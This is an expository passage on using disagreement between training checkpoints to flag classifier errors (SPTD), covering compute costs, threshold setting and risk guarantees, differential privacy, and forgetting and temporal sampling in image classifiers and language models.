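| Ensemble of 10, SPTD with 10 checkpoints each | 10 | 4.5 GB | 100 |

In his thesis, Rabanser calls the storage negligible and assumes at most 50 checkpoints when he compares the resources that methods require. That is reasonable for a network of this size, but storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Some training programs also delete all but the latest few checkpoints, which removes the training history that SPTD needs.

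With ten checkpoints, SPTD needs the same storage and prediction time as a ten-member ensemble, and a tenth of the training. However, the detailed accuracy figures that show SPTD matching the ensemble come from runs with 800 to 2,200 checkpoints. With 1,600 checkpoints, each prediction takes 160 times as much computing as the ensemble's. The claim that SPTD performs as well with the same computing per prediction is based on the test with fewer checkpoints, so it applies only when the system rejects no more than about half of the inputs.

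SPTD takes less computing to train than the ensemble but more for each prediction, so which one uses less overall depends on the number of predictions. Training on one image takes roughly as much computing as three forward passes, so 200 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 30 million passes. The ensemble needs nine more such runs than SPTD, or about 270 million passes. With 1,600 checkpoints, SPTD uses 1,590 more passes per prediction than the ensemble, so it uses more computing overall after about 170,000 predictions. With 50 checkpoints, it does so only after almost 7 million predictions.

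Once the threshold is fixed, the system could also skip many passes by checking the latest checkpoints first. In the earlier example with ten checkpoints, k = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, a disagreement at checkpoint 9 adds 0.81, so the system can reject the input after two passes. If checkpoints 5 to 9 all agree with the final model, the remaining four weights total only 0.30, so the system can accept after six passes. This shortcut follows from the formula and would not change any decision, but Rabanser and colleagues did not test it.

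### Spacing and the learning rate

The tests varied the number of checkpoints but not the learning-rate schedule, so advice about spacing has to be inferred. On the CIFAR datasets, the learning rate started at 0.01 and halved every 25 epochs. The sum of the learning rate over all training steps is a crude measure of how far the parameters could move. The second half of training accounts for only 6% of that sum, but with k = 2 it gets 88% of the weight in the score.

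With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the ninth comes at epoch 180. The remaining 20 epochs run at 1/128 of the original learning rate, so weighted by learning rate they equal about a sixth of an epoch at the start of training. Checkpoint 9 will therefore agree with the final model on nearly every input and catch few errors.

Very early checkpoints have the opposite problem, since most of their disagreements only reflect their lower accuracy. With k = 2, the first tenth of training carries 0.1% of the total weight, so leaving it out should hardly affect which inputs a system rejects at high coverage. At low coverage, leaving it out would create more ties.

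An engineer with room for ten checkpoints should probably take most of them from the period when the network is already fairly accurate and the learning rate is still large enough to change its predictions. The engineer could find this period by saving more checkpoints at first, measuring how often each one disagrees with the final model on validation images the final model gets wrong and on those it gets right, and keeping the checkpoints for which these two rates differ most clearly.

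### Setting the threshold

The usual way to choose a threshold is to score labelled validation inputs and count the errors among those that each threshold would accept. The 5,000 invented validation predictions from the earlier example give these results:

| Highest accepted score | Coverage | Error rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 93% | 4.4% |
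| 2 | 98% | 6.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 7.0% |

A user who can tolerate errors in 4% of answers would set the threshold at 0.5, or slightly higher after checking the scores between 0.5 and 1. A user who only needs a certain coverage doesn't need labels. If staff can review a tenth of the cases, for example, the user can set the threshold at the score that 90% of inputs fall below.

For their main results, Rabanser and colleagues set the thresholds on the test set, as earlier studies had done. This is harmless when drawing a curve, but it can't be done in real use. To check whether it affected the results, they randomly split the test set in half five times, each time setting the thresholds on one half and measuring accuracy on the other. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the main ones, as they were when the thresholds were set on images taken from the original training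 set.

The check with random halves was almost certain to pass, because two large random samples from the same collection have nearly the same scores and error rates. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that performance can get worse when new inputs differ from the validation set. If the new images are blurred and their predicted labels keep changing during training, scores rise and coverage falls, which the staff can notice without knowing the correct labels. Stable errors, such as those caused by a shortcut, don't raise the scores, so the staff can't notice them this way.

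### A guarantee for the error rate

A threshold that gives a 3.1% error rate on validation data may, by chance, give a higher one on new inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed an algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), that accounts for this. It works with any score, including SPTD and softmax response, but assumes that the labelled examples and the new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

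The user chooses a target error rate and a small probability α that the guarantee may fail. SGR sorts the m labelled examples by score and tries about log₂ m thresholds in a binary search. If a threshold accepts n examples with e errors among them, SGR calculates an upper limit b for the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\alpha}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

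The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true rate is b. If the limit is below the target, SGR tries a threshold that accepts more inputs; otherwise, it tries one that accepts fewer.

In the invented example, the threshold of 0.5 accepts 4,300 predictions with 134 errors. For α = 0.001, the limit is about 4.2%, so a user who needs a guarantee of 4% would have to choose a lower threshold. Small validation sets raise the limit because fewer examples are accepted. With m still at 5,000, a threshold that accepts 1,000 examples with no errors has a limit of 0.94%, and one that accepts only 100 with no errors has a limit of 9%.

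Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem covers only the limit that SGR reports, although *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) presents the result as a guarantee that the error rate will not exceed the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the reported limit can be far from the target if the score ranks errors very badly, so users should check it. The published proof sketch also has a gap, because it treats the thresholds as fixed in advance although the search uses the labels to pick them. Dividing α by m instead of by the logarithm of m would be a cautious correction, and in the example it raises the limit from 4.2% to about 4.7%.

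Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with softmax response and α = 0.001. On CIFAR-100, a target error rate of 5% gave 44.5% coverage and a test error rate of 4.1%, and a target of 10% gave 59.5% coverage and a test error rate of 9.4%. The test error rate stayed below the reported limit in every experiment.

But the reported limits on the error rate are lower than the formula gives. For CIFAR-10 and a target of 1%, the threshold accepted about 3,911 of 5,000 labelled images, with about 31 errors. The paper gives a limit of 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.5%. Even a true error rate of 1.2% would produce 31 errors or fewer about 1% of the time, ten times as often as α permits. The experiments may have used a different value of α from the stated one. It is safer to calculate the limit from the formula, though coverage will probably be lower than the paper reports.

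The guarantee also requires labelled examples that were not used to design the score. An engineer who uses the validation set to choose k or the checkpoints needs a separate set for SGR.

### Training with differential privacy

A network trained on medical records can reveal something about the patients. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that no single record has much influence on the result. A randomized training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

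$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small violation. Suppose a result has a 1% probability when a patient's record is left out. Ignoring δ, including the record can raise this to at most 2.7% with ε = 1 and 20% with ε = 3. With ε = 7, the formula sets no useful limit, because e⁷ is about 1,100.

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It first limits each example's influence by shortening its gradient if it exceeds a maximum length. If the maximum is 10, a gradient of length 25 shrinks to 10 and one of length 4 stays the same. DP-SGD then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. The privacy loss grows with each step, and the noise usually makes the network less accurate.

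SPTD suits private training because of a property called post-processing, which means that calculations on the output of a private procedure cause no further privacy loss as long as they don't use the training data again. Standard accounting for DP-SGD covers every step of the run, so the privacy guarantee includes the checkpoints. SPTD meets the condition because it uses only those checkpoints and the new input.

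Combining checkpoints doesn't improve privacy either. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) explains that standard accounting can't give a weighted average of checkpoints from one run a better guarantee than that of the least private checkpoint, which is typically the last. Releasing intermediate models may cause additional privacy loss if the accounting assumes they remain secret. If the threshold is computed from sensitive validation records, releasing it can also reveal something about the people in those records, whom the guarantee for the training set doesn't cover.

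An ensemble uses the training data once per member, so the privacy losses add up. If each of M networks satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the ensemble satisfies only about (√M ε, Mδ). To keep the total at ε, each member can have an ε of only about ε/√M. For a total of 1, that is about 0.45 per member in an ensemble of five and 0.32 in an ensemble of ten, so each member needs more noise than a single network would.

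### The 2023 tests

In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don’t Know* (2023), Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues compared six methods on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers and traffic signs. They trained ResNet-18 networks without privacy and with ε at 7, 3 and 1, using five random seeds for each combination. SPTD, which then had a different name, used k = 3. The ensemble's five members shared the privacy budget.

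Stopping the better networks early to equalize accuracy would also have changed their level of privacy, because a run that stops early uses only part of its privacy budget. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compared the methods by excess area, where lower is better. They also measured how much coverage a private network had to give up to match the accuracy of a non-private network that answers on every input. The table gives the results for ε = 1.

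| Dataset | Excess area, softmax response | Excess area, ensemble | Excess area, SPTD | Coverage, softmax response | Coverage, ensemble | Coverage, SPTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 65% | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.205 | 0.222 | 0.152 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| House numbers | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 49% | 22% | 59% |
| Traffic signs | 0.109 | 0.127 | 0.062 | 13% | 10% | 30% |

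SPTD had the smallest excess area of all six methods on every dataset at ε = 1 and ε = 3. At ε = 7 its lead was small or absent, and the ensemble did better on traffic signs. The clearest evidence for SPTD is its lead over softmax response, because both need only one training run and can use the full privacy budget. The ensemble's members had to train with more noise, so lower accuracy may explain part of its deficit.

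Even with SPTD, abstaining could not always make up for the accuracy lost to private training. At ε = 7, SPTD matched the non-private accuracy at 78% to 93% coverage on three datasets, but at only 26% coverage on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, the CIFAR-10 coverage was 4%, which is no larger than the variation between runs.

Dividing the training data among the ensemble's members avoids the shared budget. Each record then affects only one network, so every network can use the full ε. Rabanser and colleagues tried this without privacy, at ε = 7 and at ε = 1. In all three settings, the divided ensembles were less accurate and had a larger excess area on all four datasets, presumably because each member had less data.

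### Does privacy make errors harder to catch?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that privacy harms the ranking of errors as well as accuracy. For softmax response on CIFAR-10, the excess area rose from 0.019 without privacy to 0.205 at ε = 1. But the excess area is not fully independent of accuracy, because a network that makes more errors leaves more room for a bad ranking. If a network's accuracy is a, a random ranking has an excess area of

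$$-a \ln a$$

A random ranking has an excess area of 0.07 at 93% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%. If those were the two networks' accuracies, which are round numbers for illustration, softmax response's excess area would have risen from 28% of the random value to 59%. Relative to random, its ranking would still have become worse, but by a factor of two instead of eleven. The trend also has exceptions. On traffic signs, SPTD's excess area was 0.011 without privacy, the highest of the six methods, and 0.005 at ε = 7.

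An artificial example separates the two effects more clearly. Rabanser and colleagues drew 1,000 points of one class from a bell-shaped distribution and added a single point of another class far away. A logistic regression without privacy classified the lone point correctly, while private models with ε at 7, 3 and 1 all got it wrong. The stronger the privacy, the more confident the model was in the wrong class, and the less the softmax response could help to catch the error. This follows from the definition of differential privacy, which requires a model to be nearly the same with or without any one record.

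They found a similar effect in real images when they removed 50% to 99% of one class from the training data of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Without privacy, softmax response accepted images of the rare class late, and among those images it accepted the correctly classified ones first. With strong privacy and a very rare class, it often accepted the misclassified ones first.

These experiments used only softmax response, so they don't show whether SPTD would do better on rare cases. DP-SGD's noise keeps the parameters moving, which may create useful disagreement about inputs near a class boundary. This could explain SPTD's good results at ε = 1. However, the privacy guarantee applies to every checkpoint. If none of them can learn the label of a lone record far from its own class, they may all agree on the wrong label, and SPTD would accept the prediction.

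## When an earlier checkpoint was right: image classifiers and language models

SPTD flags the final label as a possible error when checkpoints disagree with it, but never replaces it. If an earlier label was right, a system could in principle use that label instead of abstaining. This is harder than flagging an error, because the system has to determine which other label to trust. In the earlier two-class example, switching to the late checkpoint's label at every disagreement would correct 250 errors and create 350 new ones.

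### Test images that a network loses

Forgetting events concern training examples, but networks also start to misclassify test images that they once classified correctly. In *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks*, Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall (2024) measure this with the forget fraction, the share of test images that a checkpoint classifies correctly and the final model gets wrong. In the two-class example, the late checkpoint's forget fraction is 2.5%, so the final model gets 250 images wrong that the checkpoint got right, even though accuracy rises from 92% to 93%. Stern and colleagues call this local overfitting, because the network gets worse on some kinds of images while improving overall.

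The experiments covered two kinds of convolutional network and two kinds of vision transformer, trained on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. All of them came to misclassify some test images that they had classified correctly earlier in training, even when test accuracy never fell. The share of such images, called the forget fraction, was larger for bigger networks of similar accuracy, and for a ResNet-18 trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images.

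Stern and colleagues argue that random fluctuations cannot explain all of this, because the network had classified many of its final errors correctly during much of training. But a prediction that switches at random between the correct class and another is also right about half the time. *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (Stern and Weinshall, 2023) adds that the last correct prediction for many of these images came within the same span of epochs, which hints at a common cause. A falling learning rate could still be that cause, since it would stop many predictions from fluctuating at about the same time.

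But systematic losses can occur, and deep linear networks are simple enough to show how. Their weights for the main directions of variation in the data reach their final values before the weights for minor directions do. Suppose a classifier predicts the positive class if the weighted sum of two features is above 0. Both weights start at 0 and approach 1, but at each step the first covers half of its remaining distance and the second only 5%.

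A positive example has the feature values 1 and −2. After four training steps, the network's weights are 0.94 and 0.19, so the weighted sum is 0.57 and the predicted label is right. From step 14 on, the sum is negative and the label is wrong. Stern and colleagues applied their analysis of such networks to real image datasets, and the images they identified overlapped considerably with those that real networks had classified correctly at first and later got wrong.

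SPTD gives little weight to an early loss of this kind. With k = 2, an image that the network labels correctly for the first half of training and incorrectly afterwards gets only an eighth of the maximum score.

When some training labels are wrong, networks misclassify more of the test images they had classified correctly earlier in training. Test accuracy can rise, fall while the network memorizes the wrong labels, and rise again. Stern and colleagues found that most of the images gained in the second rise were ones the network had also misclassified before accuracy fell, not ones it had just lost. An earlier checkpoint can therefore be right about many images that the final model gets wrong, even if overall accuracy has recovered.

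### What combining checkpoints recovers

Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, try to recover the lost images with a method called Knowledge Fusion. Using labelled validation images, it finds the checkpoint that correctly classifies the most images the final model gets wrong. It averages the softmax outputs of that checkpoint and its two neighbours, and mixes the result into the final model's output:

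$$p = \varepsilon\, p_{\text{earlier}} + (1 - \varepsilon)\, p_{\text{final}}$$

The method tries values of ε from 0 to 1 and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. It then looks for another checkpoint to add to the mixture, and stops when accuracy no longer improves.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the earlier checkpoints give a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat. If the final model gives "dog" 55%, the mixture gives it 46% and the label changes to "cat". If the final model gives "dog" 95%, the mixture still gives it 78%. With a small ε, the earlier checkpoints can change the label only when the final model's confidence is low, so mixing avoids many of the new errors that simple switching would create.

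The table gives a ResNet-18's test accuracy in percent. The wrong labels follow a fixed pattern for CIFAR-100 and are random for TinyImageNet. The last column is for a single new network trained to imitate the mixture's outputs, a technique called distillation.

| Training data | Single network | Ensemble of separate networks | Knowledge Fusion | Distilled Knowledge Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
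| CIFAR-100 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% wrong labels | 67.1 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% wrong labels | 50.0 | 55.2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 65.3 | 71.9 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 20% wrong labels | 56.3 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 62.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 40% wrong labels | 49.8 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 56.3 |

With the original labels, Knowledge Fusion removed only about 2% of the errors on CIFAR-100 and 9% on TinyImageNet. When 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, it removed 27%. It raised the accuracy of four networks trained on ImageNet by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, which removed 3% to 7% of their errors. These figures are net of any new errors the mixture made.

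The result also depends on the baseline. In 2023, Stern and Weinshall reported a gain of about 1 point over the last checkpoint on CIFAR-100. The table shows half that gain over the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Choosing a good stopping point may therefore recover part of the lost accuracy without mixing checkpoints.

Stern and colleagues see the improvement as confirmation that networks forget useful information late in training. But averaging would also help if the predicted labels merely fluctuated. On ImageNet, a plain average of evenly spaced checkpoints matched or nearly matched Knowledge Fusion for two of the four networks (83.8% for both methods with MaxViT, and 83.9% against 84.0% with ConvNeXt). For ViT, however, Knowledge Fusion reached 80.3%, while neither of the two plain averages exceeded 79.5%.

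With distillation, predicting on a new input again takes only one pass through one network, but distillation requires another training run. Some of its benefit may be unrelated to lost images, because earlier studies that Stern and colleagues cite found that a network can improve by learning from its own predictions.

Knowledge Fusion needs labelled data to choose the checkpoints and how much weight to give each. The main experiments used half of the test set for this and measured accuracy on the other half, but setting aside part of the training set worked about as well. Stern and Weinshall found that 5% to 10% of the checkpoints provided almost all of the improvement.

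A system could use the mixture's label and still abstain when the checkpoints disagree. The mixture can correct an error only if some checkpoint gave the right label, so the remaining errors might be harder to flag. Testing SPTD on the mixture's predictions would show whether this matters.

### Answers that language models lose

Language models also lose correct answers during training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this temporal forgetting in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version of each model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and another to imitate worked solutions. They saved eight checkpoints per run and tested each on five sets of questions.

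The table shows the results for the general 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. "Lost" means that at least one earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the final model did not. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Questions | Final model right | Some checkpoint right | Lost | Lost, as a share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% | 60% |
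| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% | 32% |
| AMC | 47.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 57% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 23.4% | 16.7% | 18% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 62% |

According to the abstract, an earlier checkpoint had correctly answered 6.4% to 56.1% of the questions that the final model got wrong, but the paper's tables define these figures as shares of all questions. As shares of the questions the final model got wrong, the results for MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA-Diamond range from 17% to 75% across the six training runs.

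These shares are large partly because eight checkpoints get eight chances. Suppose every checkpoint has the same probability r of solving a question, and their answers are independent. If the final model gets it wrong, the probability that at least one of the seven earlier checkpoints got it right is

$$1 - (1 - r)^7$$

For r = 10%, this is 52%, so about half of the errors would count as lost even though no checkpoint was better than the final model.

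This kind of luck is easiest to see when a model samples its answers at random, because even a single checkpoint can solve a question on one try and fail on the next. Li and colleagues avoided this when they measured forgetting by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Repeating a question should then give the same answer. But a small change in the parameters can still alter an early token and, as a result, the rest of the solution, so some of the differences between checkpoints are still due to luck.

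Lucky guesses are a bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed at every checkpoint would get 25% of them right at the final checkpoint and 90% right at one or more of eight checkpoints. The 75% in the table is below that 90%, so the GPQA results are weak evidence that the model lost an ability. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for lucky guesses when it counts answers that change from right to wrong.

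Comparing only two versions of a model reduces the effect of luck. Li and colleagues compared 13 published models with the models they were built from. On average over three sets of questions, the starting model was right and the finished model wrong on 6% to 16% of the questions. For example, OpenR1-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from its starting model's 42.5%, but on 9.2% of the questions only the starting model was right.

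### Drawing answers from several checkpoints

To recover lost answers, Li and colleagues propose temporal sampling. Instead of drawing all k answers from the final model, a system takes turns among the t most recent checkpoints. If checkpoint j solves a problem with probability r in one try and supplies k with the subscript j of the answers, the probability that at least one answer is correct is

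$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t} (1 - r_j)^{k_j}$$

Suppose the final model never solves a problem but an earlier checkpoint solves it 20% of the time. If we sample ten answers from the final model, there is no chance that at least one is correct. If we sample five from each, the chance is 67%. When the rates are reversed, splitting the samples lowers the chance from 89% to 67%, so at these rates splitting gains more on the first kind of problem than it loses on the second.

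Li and colleagues tested this with eight checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of the 7-billion-parameter model. With 64 answers per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. This comparison is better evidence than the count of lost answers because both methods use the same number of tries. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems.

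A correct answer among 64 is useful only if the system can find it. A program can check some answers, such as code with tests, but for others the system needs a rule for choosing. Li and colleagues tried two rules. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, gained more than 8, 7 and 7 points on the three sets. Choosing the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest gained more than 7, 8 and 1 points. On AIME 2024, the majority-vote score rose from 13% to just over 21%, or about two or three more problems solved.

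Eight full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 112 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Li and colleagues also tested LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters, so each checkpoint stores only those. Sampling from eight LoRA checkpoints again did better than sampling from the last one. All the training runs used mathematics problems, and it is unclear whether the gains carry over to larger models or other subjects.

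None of this shows that disagreement between checkpoints can flag a language model's errors. Counting lost answers requires knowing the correct answers, and answers that end up right can also change during training. But mathematics problems usually have short final answers that a program can compare, so anyone with the saved outputs could calculate an SPTD score for each question and measure how well it ranks the final model's errors.

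### What free text would require

For most other questions, two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. "The war ended in 1648" and "It lasted until 1648" should count as agreement about when a war ended. An SPTD score would therefore need a test of meaning, such as a second model that judges whether each answer implies the other. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing measure, semantic entropy, that calculates uncertainty over meanings instead of word sequences. Mistakes in such a test would distort the score. Two long answers could also agree on some points and contradict each other on others.

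If the model samples its answers at random, one answer per checkpoint isn't enough either. A natural replacement for the yes-or-no disagreement is the share of m sampled answers from checkpoint t that differ in meaning from the answer the user received:

$$a_t(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer } i \text{ from checkpoint } t \text{ differs from the final answer}\big]$$

This share is usually above 0 even for the final model. If 40% of the final model's own samples differ from the answer it gave, a checkpoint with the same 40% is no sign that the model changed its answer during training. The score would need to subtract the final model's share to measure only the change during training. With ten samples, a true share of 40% could easily come out as 20% or 60%. Checking one answer with ten samples from each of 20 checkpoints would mean generating 200 answers.

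Choosing checkpoints is also difficult because developers train a language model in stages, first on general text and then on instructions or rewards. Early checkpoints learned a different task and may not answer the question. Disagreement with them may therefore reflect the change of task rather than an error, and Rabanser gave a similar warning about changing data. Using only checkpoints from the last stage would reduce this problem.

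Most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints, so people who use a model through a company's interface can sample many answers from the final version but can't compare them with answers from earlier versions. Developers could run this comparison internally, and so could anyone who trains an open model further and saves the checkpoints.

Little or no published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use training checkpoints to flag wrong answers from language models. The closest research compares repeated answers from one finished model. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) studied false answers from four language models on three sets of factual questions. It separated errors that a model repeated consistently from errors where the model's answers varied. The AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 lower for the consistent errors.

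Some of that gap is expected, because a detector that measures how much answers vary will miss errors that don't vary. Still, the consistent errors resemble the stable errors that SPTD misses, and they can be common. The harder group made up 16% to 77% of errors, depending on the model. The same question often fell into different groups for different models, so comparing several models might expose errors that one model repeats.

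### Instability within one answer

Chen and colleagues looked for instability while a language model writes a single answer. At every step the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Their signal adds two quantities calculated from the most probable ones:

$$I_t = D_t + H_t$$

Here t counts tokens, not checkpoints. D measures how much the probabilities changed since the previous step, from 0 for no change to about 0.69 for no overlap. H is the entropy of the current probabilities. An answer's instability score is the highest value of I in that answer.

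On 300 school mathematics problems, this score separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74, depending on the model and the sampling settings. For one small Llama model, D alone was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52, because it was nearly the same for every answer. The score's performance on that model therefore seems to come mostly from the entropy, which makes the score closer to an ordinary measure of uncertainty than its name suggests.

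The timing of the peak also mattered. In 100 answers from the same Llama model, accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the answer and 14% when it came in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that after an early peak the model still has time to recover. But the 14% figure comes from only 14 answers, two of them right. The model also solved 38% of these problems but only about 12% of those in the main test, so the two runs must have differed in some important way.

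Chen and colleagues call errors with low instability "stable-but-wrong" and attribute them to missing knowledge or misleading rules of thumb. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, correct answers were very rare and most errors were stable-but-wrong. The signal reversed on this dataset, with less stable answers more likely to be right.

These results resemble the pattern behind SPTD, in which late changes signal errors and stable errors go undetected, but they are not evidence about checkpoints. While a model writes an answer, its parameters stay fixed and each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has little chance to correct a late mistake. Checkpoints have different parameters, and each one answers the question without using earlier checkpoints' answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation of why late instability matters therefore does not apply to training.
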